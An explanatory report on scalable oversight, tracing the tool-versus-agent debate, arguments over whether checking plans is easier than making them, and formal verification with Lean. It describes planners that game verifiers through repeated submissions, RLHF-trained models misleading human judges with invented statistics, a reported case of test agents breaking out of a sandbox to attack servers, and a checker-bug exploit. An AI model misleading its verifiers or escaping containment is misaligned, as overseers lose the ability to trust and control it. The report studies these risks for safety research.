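# Scalable oversight: checking AI-made plans with the help of AI

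## What does it mean to let an AI plan and have people check?

Scalable oversight is an area of AI safety research on how to reliably judge the outputs of AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people overseeing them. In one proposal, an AI (the planner) writes a plan for solving a hard problem, and a person (the verifier) accepts or rejects it. Other AI systems (the assistants) help the verifier, for example by pointing out flaws or answering smaller questions about the plan. Nobody acts on the plan until the verifier has accepted it.

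If an AI plans and people check, people could use the knowledge of a system more capable than themselves and still make the decision. This works only if checking a plan is easier than making one, and if whoever checks the plan can notice what it leaves out.

In a hypothetical example, a flood wall of 1,024 concrete sections protects a town. The town council gives an AI planner the inspection records, sensor readings and river data, and asks how to repair the wall. The planner's plan lists 37 sections as defective and sets out a fourteen-week repair schedule. It also forecasts which streets will close, where groundwater will drain, and how high the river can rise before water gets through. The council's engineer is the verifier. If she accepts the plan, contractors start work, and she may not learn that it missed a defective section until the next flood.

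### Tool AI and the planning oracle

An early version of this arrangement comes from an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of intellectual work. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was looking into the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on making AGI safe. He asked Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, why a computer that could work out the consequences of possible actions should do anything more than report them.

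In the emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the model for such a machine is Google Maps. The user enters a destination, and the program returns directions and a picture of the route. The user can add a constraint, or notice that the destination was wrong and enter another. The program does not drive the car. On 18 May Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a few lines of pseudocode, which do the following:

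1. `construct_utility_function` takes the user's request and turns it into a scoring rule. Karnofsky assumed that it would understand a request about as well as a person does.
2. A loop goes through every entry in a fixed list of possible actions.
3. For each action, `prediction_function` forecasts the outcome from a fixed body of data, larger than any person could process.
4. `utility_function` gives the forecast outcome a score.
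5. If the score beats the best one so far, the program stores the action as the new leader.
6. When the loop ends, `report` displays the leading action. It breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different conditions.

No line of the program carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` would have to do something that the people and computers of the day could not. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn chose that one. Tallinn had already asked what would stop a powerful predictor from causing damage while it worked on a very hard question. He also pointed out that anyone could wrap the program in a short "master" loop that queries it and executes the answers. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, though he expected the larger danger to come from a greedy or malicious user. Tallinn has turned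 out to be right about the loop. Developers routinely turn language models that answer questions into agents by giving them tools and running them repeatedly, so the execution step stays out only if people keep choosing to leave it out.

A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, gave the distinction its familiar names, "tool" and "agent". Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The agent then executes the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a user. The tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception in the summary, because the summarising step doesn't maximise anything.

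Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), where he renamed the proposed machine a "planning Oracle". This report uses "planning oracle" to mean an AI that only outputs answers or plans and leaves others to carry them out. Yudkowsky objected that the pseudocode lists four difficult parts without specifying how any of them work: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, searching for a plan, and explaining the plan to the user.

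No program can loop through all possible actions, so how it searches matters to a verifier. Even route planners use shortcuts, and some of the faster ones guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. A planning oracle would return the highest-ranked plan among those its search found, so a plan's top ranking is weaker evidence in its favor than the pseudocode suggests.

Yudkowsky's strongest objections were about the explanation. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. Or suppose a planning oracle outputs a DNA sequence, along with the claim that the resulting protein will cure cancer. He wrote that people could not work out for themselves whether the chain of amino acids would even fold into the predicted shape.

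The folding claim in that last example is now much easier to check. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and biologists now use such predictors routinely. A verifier with Yudkowsky's DNA sequence could test the claim quickly, using a tool the planner had no part in making. (Even in 2012, a laboratory could have made the protein and tried to measure its shape, at far greater cost.) But the predictor doesn't give her reasoning she can follow, so she has to rely on how well its past predictions matched measured structures. Better tools let her check the plan further before she has to take something on faith, but it still takes experiments and clinical trials to find out whether a protein of that shape cures anyone.

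Yudkowsky argued against fixing this by making understandability part of what the program maximises, because `report` would then become an optimiser too and could go wrong like any other. In an example he adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and certain, and the patient believes it and ends his life. The disease is gone, the cost is zero, and the prediction was accurate. If the score instead counts only how good the outcome is, the program may do best by reporting something false that leads the user to act in a way that raises the score.

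In the comments, Karnofsky proposed instead to keep optimisation out of the display altogether. A fixed procedure would print the plan in readable form, and a second would answer questions about its effects. People would examine the results, adjust the program and try again before carrying anything out by other means. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could choose which effects to mention. A plan to free up computer storage might overwrite everyone's music. A program with no information that music matters might not list this as an effect, and a program that listed every effect would never finish. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software handles this problem all the time. For example, people can read the map in Google Maps without being able to read its internal calculations. Yudkowsky responded with the example of the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings.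 The entry blended 107 algorithms, and people could hardly explain any single recommendation it made.

They did not settle the question. Karnofsky's argument is strongest when a plan is easy to show as a picture, as a route is, and when a bad result means only a wrong turn. The flood-wall plan has an easy-to-read map with 37 marked sections, but the engineer can learn almost nothing from it about whether the other 987 are sound. Much of the later research on assistants can be read as an attempt to write `report` properly.

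### Where the term "scalable oversight" comes from

Dario Amodei took part in Karnofsky's phone call with Tallinn as an outside participant. Five years later, he was the first-named author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the term "scalable oversight" for one of the five research problems it listed about accidents in machine learning.

Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that cleans offices. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting its work closely for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. But a robot rewarded when no dirt is visible can earn its reward by hiding the dirt. Amodei and colleagues proposed giving the robot the verdict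 from a close inspection only occasionally, so that it has to learn which quicker signals predict that verdict, and under what conditions. As a first experiment, they suggested simple control tasks in which the agent sees its reward on a random tenth of its attempts.

The person in that example is able to judge the office but lacks the time. Later uses of the term also cover cases where more time would not be enough. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives both reasons for needing scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some behaviour, such as writing intricate code or summarising whole books, is too complex to evaluate easily. Google DeepMind calls much the same thing "amplified oversight".

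People disagree about which of the two difficulties deserves more attention. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that cost does. On this view, people could eventually understand most individual actions of an AI not much smarter than themselves, but there will be a great many actions and a limited budget for checking each one. The aim is then to get better judgement from each hour of human work.

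The flood wall presents both difficulties. If the engineer needs half a day to examine one section (another invented figure), the whole wall would take her 512 working days. An assistant that organised the evidence so that she needed only ten minutes per section would cut this to about 171 hours, a little over four weeks. But she may be unable to judge the forecast of groundwater movement however long she spends on it, and an assistant that only saves her time would not help with that.

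### Checking the plan and checking where it came from

The engineer can judge the plan by examining it directly or by considering how it was produced. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused verification in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*. Measuring how much electricity a new solar cell produces is output-focused. Trusting the cell because its manufacturer has made working cells before, or because of the principles used to build it, is process-focused.

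An outside auditor's report on the cell counts as output-focused in this scheme, as long as the auditor's reliability doesn't depend on the manufacturer's. An auditor whom the manufacturer pays and staffs adds little. The same condition applies to an AI assistant, whose agreement is poor evidence if it shares the planner's blind spots or works towards the same ends.

Pure output checking is rare. Carlsmith offers the factors of a large number as a candidate, because anyone can multiply two proposed factors and check the product, regardless of who or what supplied them. Tests on a solar cell are less conclusive, because a far more intelligent designer might build a cell to pass the tests and fail afterwards. We usually trust such tests partly because we know an ordinary company made the cell. We have less of that knowledge when an AI makes the plan, so the same tests may justify less confidence.

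In the flood-wall plan, the mix varies from claim to claim. The engineer can send a crew to drill into a section that the plan lists as defective, and she can check that the schedule never books one crane in two places at once. She can't check the forecast this way, because the events it predicts haven't happened yet. She can question its assumptions and rerun its calculations, but in the end she has to trust a method, perhaps because it predicted past floods well. Carlsmith notes that all trust in a forecast is process-focused in this sense. If she relies on the planner's own record on questions that people could check, she must also assume that the planner behaves the same way on questions they can't check.

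### Verdicts that train and verdicts that approve

Developers can use verdicts on plans to train the planner. They collect many verdicts, or train a reward model to imitate them, and adjust the planner to produce more plans that verifiers accept. A verdict can also serve as permission to carry out a particular plan. A verifier accurate enough for training may be much too unreliable to give that permission.

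The reason is clearest in Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment*. Christiano, who worked on several of the methods for strengthening a verifier, calls a situation low-stakes when no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but its developers keep collecting data and retraining it, so it recovers before anything irreversible happens. This assumes that the AI cannot quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources.

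Formally, the condition is that the total loss, compared with a system that always decides as it should, stays within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Here ρ is the most that any one decision can gain or lose, k is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions, and T is the total number of decisions. If ρ and k are both 1 and we ignore the constant, the permitted loss is 100 over 10,000 decisions, an average of 1% of the maximum per decision, while over a single decision it is the full maximum.

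Christiano can derive such a bound only for a mathematically convenient class of learning problems, and he has a heuristic argument for neural networks. The derivation also requires a training signal that is right on average. A verifier's random errors cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but training amplifies a consistent bias. For example, if the engineer tends to accept plans with confident summaries, the planner learns to write them.

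A single error in approving the flood-wall plan could be disastrous, so a good average record is not enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects limited human oversight to be sufficient in the average case but warns that it can miss rare failures, particularly when a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained on. Cheaper AI judges can cover many more cases but are less accurate in each.

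Suppose the engineer has already judged 200 of this planner's proposals, for culverts and footbridges, and was right about 198. The two mistakes hardly matter if her judgments are used as training data. But for the wall, she needs to know whether her judgment of this plan would be a third mistake, and her record on culverts and footbridges is weak evidence about that. She also can't refuse every plan she is unsure about, because if the planner is right about the wall, its 37 defective sections will still be there when the river rises.

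## Is checking a plan easier than making one?

Researchers disagree about how often checking a plan takes less skill and time than writing one. The argument usually starts from computer science, which has a class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

### Solutions that are quick to check

Suppose the council wants to split the 37 repairs into three phases. Certain pairs of repairs can't share a phase, because together they would close both roads into a neighbourhood. There are 3³⁷ ways to assign the repairs to phases, or about 450 million billion. To check the planner's proposed schedule, the engineer only has to go through the list of at most 666 conflicting pairs and see whether any pair shares a phase. She doesn't need to know how the planner found the schedule, or whether the planner is honest.

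This problem belongs to NP, a class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The problems that a computer can also solve from scratch in polynomial time make up the class P. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP. If they are right, no method of finding three-phase schedules stays quick on every case as the number of repairs grows, while checking a proposed schedule always does. (Existing software would schedule 37 repairs in moments. The gap opens up on larger problems.)

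The definition guarantees a short proof only when the answer is "yes". If the planner reports that no three-phase schedule exists, no known kind of short proof is always available for the engineer to check. She would have similar trouble checking a claim that a schedule is the cheapest possible, because that claim is about all the schedules the planner didn't propose.

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, applied the same reasoning to software in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Leike imagined a language model that writes an entire codebase. A human reviewer will probably miss some of its subtle bugs. But if a second model, an AI critic, points to a suspicious line and gives an input that triggers the bug, she can confirm the bug far more easily than she could have found it herself. No equally short report can show that a codebase has no bugs, so if the critic finds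 nothing, the reviewer still has to judge how good it is at finding them.

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, took "evaluation is easier than generation" to be a very general principle. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. He also gave figures for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that chose papers at random would still agree a little over 60% of the time. Two committees can also agree because they missed the same flaw.

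Leike himself listed exceptions. It is easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted dog picture. Low-quality nutritional supplements are common because buyers have no laboratory to test them. He also warned that outputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. If an AI's code might be malicious, a reviewer can't just run it to see what happens, and may find it easier to write the code herself than to find a hidden flaw.

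### Programs that may never stop

Software also supplies a standard counterexample. It is trivial to write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever: one line that prints a word will do. Deciding whether someone else's program halts is impossible in general. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and a version of the proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose there is a checker, H, that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly whether the program halts on that input.
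2. Write a program, D, that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p would halt when given its own text. D then does the opposite: it runs forever if p would halt, and halts if p would run forever.
3. Give D its own text. If D halts, H must have reported that it runs forever. If D runs forever, H must have reported that it halts. H is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

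A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

A verifier doesn't need H, though, because she has to judge only one plan, not every possible plan. The theorem matters to her only if a planner can easily produce particular outputs that she can't judge, which it can. For example, a student could write a program in minutes that searches for positive whole numbers x, y, z and n, with n greater than 2, such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, and halts if it finds them. The program never halts, but knowing that requires Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

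The verifier can refuse programs like this one by accepting only programs in which every loop repeats a fixed number of times. Every program she accepts will then halt, but she will also reject many others that would have halted. A better rule also lets the planner use more complicated programs if it supplies a proof of halting that a computer can check.

Paul Christiano makes a claim about practice, and it depends on similar help from whoever made the thing being checked. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every area of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, he named software, provided that the reviewer can interact with the program, get a clear explanation of it and have its author write good tests. He also named physics, where confirming that general relativity explains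 the observations is easier than inventing it, and computer chips, which people can test by running them. The flood-wall plan only partly meets these conditions, because the engineer can ask the planner for explanations and tests but can't try out the repaired wall against a flood.

### Defects that nobody notices

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) traced most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to the difficulty of checking. He wrote that if he thoroughly researched any one of his belongings, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would expect to find a defect that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He hadn't noticed these defects when he bought the items, and because buyers don't notice them, manufacturers gain nothing by fixing them.

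He and Christiano had already argued about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These blow indoor air outside, which draws warm air in through gaps elsewhere. The owner feels the cold air from the machine and may never think about the warm air coming in.

In the comments, Wentworth argued that most real-world problems are not in NP. He can't write down a test that only the best refrigerator for him would pass, because he doesn't know his own long-term values well enough. Another commenter pointed out that his problem is not knowing what to test for, which has little to do with computing power. If Wentworth had a quick test that scored refrigerators, he could run it on every model in the shop, and choosing would be easy too.

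He also imagined a company in which 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product. The product fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, the worker who built a certain connector can't tell whether he did his job correctly, because finding the faulty part would be a large project. The flood wall example has the same structure, with 1,024 parts.

Christiano did not reply to the post, but Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, did, and on some points he spoke for Christiano too. He wrote that Wentworth had argued against a different claim. Unnoticed defects in a refrigerator show that checking is hard, but not that building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws. Another commenter wrote that they could tell a bottle was watertight without knowing how to make one.

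### Three claims that people run together

Shah's objection is easier to follow if we separate three claims:

- **Checking is easier than making.** This compares two amounts of work.
- **Checking is easy.** This compares the work of checking with the time and knowledge the verifier actually has.
- **A verifier can catch every bad plan.** This is about the worst case, including plans that someone designed to get past her.

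Suppose a team of engineers would need 10,000 hours to write the flood-wall plan and 2,000 hours to check it properly (both figures are invented). Checking the plan would take a fifth as long as writing it, but a council that can pay for only 100 hours still couldn't have it checked properly. Even a 2,000-hour check might not expose every bad plan.

Problems in NP and Leike's bug report support the claim that checking is easier than making. That makes delegation attractive, but before the council repairs the wall, it needs a check that it can afford and that catches the kinds of bad plan this planner might produce.

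In response to critics, Wentworth made a worst-case argument that people can't safely hand over the aligning of an AI system if even one of its properties is both necessary for their survival and hard to verify. His candidates for such a property included whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI. Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano at the Alignment Research Center, replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can check for. They can use each one they find to learn about the training process that produced it, and then change that process. Xu still thought that, at the current level of understanding, people had a low chance of finding everything dangerous in a very powerful system. He also denied that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and gave hiring as a case that Christiano considers hard.

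### Effects in a world nobody fully understands

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives two further arguments against relying on checks. It is a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, hosts it on its website.

One argument is that people can't tell by inspecting an AI's output whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world that people don't fully understand. To explain how a superintelligence might defeat people, Yudkowsky imagined showing a correct design for an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They couldn't work out from the design why the air would come out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they didn't know.

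But they could build one and feel the air. Much of what Christiano calls verification is this kind of test. He considered Yudkowsky's view of checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because it doesn't fit practical experience in research and development, where people can often run experiments on what someone has made.

But a test reveals only the effects that someone measures. Air conditioners that used chlorofluorocarbons cooled rooms well for decades before chemists warned, in 1974, that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Christiano accepts that AI could cause harm in comparable ways. In a footnote, he lists bad actions whose consequences people couldn't recognise for many years, and tampering with sensors by methods so unfamiliar that people wouldn't spot it however long they examined the proposed action. So he and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how much of the useful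 work lies outside such cases.

Yudkowsky also argued that any output people can fully check is too weak to matter. If people couldn't have made a plan themselves, it must rely on something the AI knows and they don't, so they can't use their own knowledge to trace all of its effects. He concluded that if people could completely trace an AI's plans in some domain, the AI would be much weaker than people in that domain. The outputs he had in mind were "pivotal acts", single acts powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

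The three-phase schedule shows that this argument is only partly right. The planner could find a schedule that no person would have found, and the engineer could still fully check that it keeps the conflicting repairs apart. But she would have checked only the condition that somebody thought to write down, not all the effects of carrying out the schedule.

Christiano replied that no particular act has to be pivotal, because AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research or demonstrating the risks convincingly. He also expects AI to transform the world well before it understands much that people don't, because it is fast and cheap. During that period, a verifier could in principle follow plans that she only lacked the time to write. The reply helps less once a planner's main advantage is its knowledge.

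### When the planner can keep trying

So far, the planner has submitted one plan and the engineer has judged it. Suppose that she accepts 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, and that half of all submissions are bad. Out of 1,000 submissions, she accepts 475 good plans and 25 bad ones, so 5% of the plans she accepts are bad.

Now suppose the planner can submit up to 30 variants of each plan and stops when she accepts one. Assume that the variants of a good plan are all good, the variants of a bad plan are all bad, and her errors on them are independent. She rejects all 30 variants of a bad plan with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so she accepts one about 79% of the time. She almost always accepts a variant of a good plan. In 1,000 cases, she now accepts about 500 good plans and 393 bad ones, so about 44% of the plans she accepts are bad.

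| Variants allowed | Chance that a bad plan gets through | Share of accepted plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 30 | 79% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

When the planner can try 100 variants, her checking achieves almost nothing, because the share of bad plans among those she approves is close to the original half. To keep that share at 5% when the planner has 30 tries, she could approve only about one in 550 bad variants.

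Counting the rejections would help her. Under the same assumptions, a plan she accepts on the second try is as likely to be bad as good. One she accepts on the third try is bad 95% of the time, because a good plan would rarely have failed twice. But she can count only the failures she sees, and a planner that can predict her verdicts can show her the variant it expects her to accept and discard the others without showing them to her.

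The result depends on the planner offering only bad plans for some problems, whether because it can't do better or because it isn't trying to. If each variant were independently as likely to be good as bad, the first one she accepted would be bad only 5% of the time, however many tries it took. Her errors also may not be independent. If all 30 variants share a flaw, she might reject every one because she always notices it, or accept the first because she never does.

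Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar effect in computer code. They had language models attempt each exercise in a programming benchmark at least 200 times and used the benchmark's own short tests as the verifier. They then used a longer set of hidden tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the short tests. For some of these models, so many accepted programs were wrong that even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

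When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. With a weak model and a large penalty, it could be zero. Exercises that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard exercise is more likely to be wrong. Retrying is safe with a proof checker, however, because it doesn't accept invalid proofs.

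### Training on what convinces people

Training can search through far more than 30 variants, and it amplifies any consistent error in people's verdicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common way to train a language model on people's verdicts, usually through a reward model.

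In the experiment's reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Each group judged outputs on 250 questions without knowing whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

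Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways: with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and with one built from the general preferences of chatbot users. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, a stand-in for the simple tests that people had written in a pilot study. RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but it changed people's verdicts a good deal:

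| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and selective quotations, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs could now pass. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds on average, against 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain their errors. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less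 often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little except sounding right.

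Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the general reward, and did not repeat the study with people. When they restored the passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

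People in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers after the models were trained. It is unclear whether a normal training setup would have produced such misleading models, and the rerun suggests that it might not have for the reading task. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. That incentive should be strongest when the person judging can't see the relevant facts, as with the engineer and the groundwater forecast.

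Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, drew a comparison with the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. If developers train a Go program to beat a single opponent of fixed strength, it learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving noticed that his own amateur play also got worse when he spent too long playing much weaker people. A verifier who doesn't change while the planner trains against her is like the Go program's fixed opponent.

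Go programs usually avoid this by playing against copies of themselves, which improve as they do, and the rules determine who wins each game. (Leike pointed out that even superhuman Go programs have simple weaknesses that can be exploited.) A few games against a strong player can expose a program's recurring mistakes. The engineer has no comparable test for the repaired wall until the river rises.

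## What must a person know to approve a plan?

When the engineer approves the flood-wall plan, she relies on answers to five questions, whether or not she has thought about them:

1. What does the town want? The council asked how to repair the wall. It presumably also wants ambulances to reach the hospital during the work, but nobody wrote that in the request.
2. Are the stated facts true? The list of 37 defective sections comes from inspection records and sensor readings, some of which may be wrong.
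3. What will the steps cause? Digging beside a section could send groundwater into nearby cellars.
4. What has the planner left out? There may be a 38th defective section, or a side effect that nobody thought to ask about.
5. What happens when events depart from the plan? The river could rise in week six, while two sections are missing.

She can rely on a measurement, a colleague or an AI assistant to answer any of the five questions, but then she needs some reason to trust that source.

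### A proof that nobody has to read

A person needs to know much less to approve a mathematical proof, provided that a computer can check it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

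*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking and rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, so nobody has to wonder what the author left out. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran several independently written checkers on the proof, and one of them finished in three and a quarter minutes.

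Anyone who accepts the result still has to trust the formal statement, the checking software and the axioms.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line. Under the hypothesis, every input where the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, except the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The formal statement also excludes the input 1, where the function has no ordinary value. Experts had already vetted the statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

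Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

No proof of that version could pass the kernel, so the mistake would be noticed. A statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily assume so.

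Statements can also be long. A recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. One person who wrote about the proof had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

The checking software can also fail. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, a second checker written separately. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that unrelated bugs in the two programs let the false proof through. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the proof passed both, but he couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a public report of the nanoda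 bug. Two independent checkers give less protection when an AI can search for a false proof that both will accept.

Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, responded with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The AI model Claude wrote the program and the proof under his supervision. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), people still have to trust that ordinary set theory is consistent, that the official Lean kernel checked the proof correctly, and that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program didn't introduce bugs. Because the compiler could have bugs, the developers made a second version in another programming language. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

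The axioms are the easiest part to inspect. An author could cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom, so checkers list every axiom a proof uses. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms.

A person can therefore accept the Riemann hypothesis after understanding one line and finding reasons to trust some software. As with the three-phase repair schedule, it doesn't matter whether the AI was honest.

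### Why the flood wall has no such statement

The council can't get this kind of certainty by asking the planner to prove in Lean that the wall will hold. Someone would first have to define the wall, the river and "hold" mathematically, and the definitions would have to match a real wall and a real river.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain why there is no equivalent of a proof checker for claims about the world. A computer can check a proof because mathematical definitions alone determine what counts as one, but the true probability of a flood depends on the world. A computer can also check that a flood forecast follows from the recorded data, but this doesn't show that the records describe the river correctly.

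As with the bugs in Leike's codebase, one example proves that a program has a security flaw, but passing tests doesn't prove that it has none. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke out and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities.

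A more capable AI doesn't remove this difficulty. Kang and Kim prove that if no program can decide which cases have a flaw, then any search with a computable limit on its attempts will miss flaws in infinitely many cases, however cleverly it chooses what to try. A better search finds more flaws for the same effort, but finding none still doesn't prove that there are none.

A crew could check that no other section of the wall is defective by drilling into all 987 of them. They couldn't check in the same way that the work will have no other harmful effects, because there is no list of possible effects to work through.

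### What a guarantee would need

Some researchers want to close part of this gap by writing down the missing mathematics. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A checking program then proves that, according to the model, the system or its output meets the specification, or it bounds the probability of failure.

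For the flood wall, the guarantee might be that the chance of water getting through during the fourteen weeks is below one in a thousand in a given model of the river, soil and concrete. The engineer could then leave the proof to a computer and spend her time on the model and the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety they would provide. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can read, through models that human experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The ranking of specifications starts with a pool of people judging by intuition, which is roughly what the engineer does now. Hand-written rules for a few limited properties rank higher, and a specification of everything people might want in every context ranks highest.

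The guarantee can't be better than the model. If the model has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong on any given day, a plan that is provably safe in the model for 98 days is safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.999⁹⁸, or about 91%. For that probability to reach 99%, the daily chance of error would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee is then weakened to match. Second, every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. Third, an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate models must be too.

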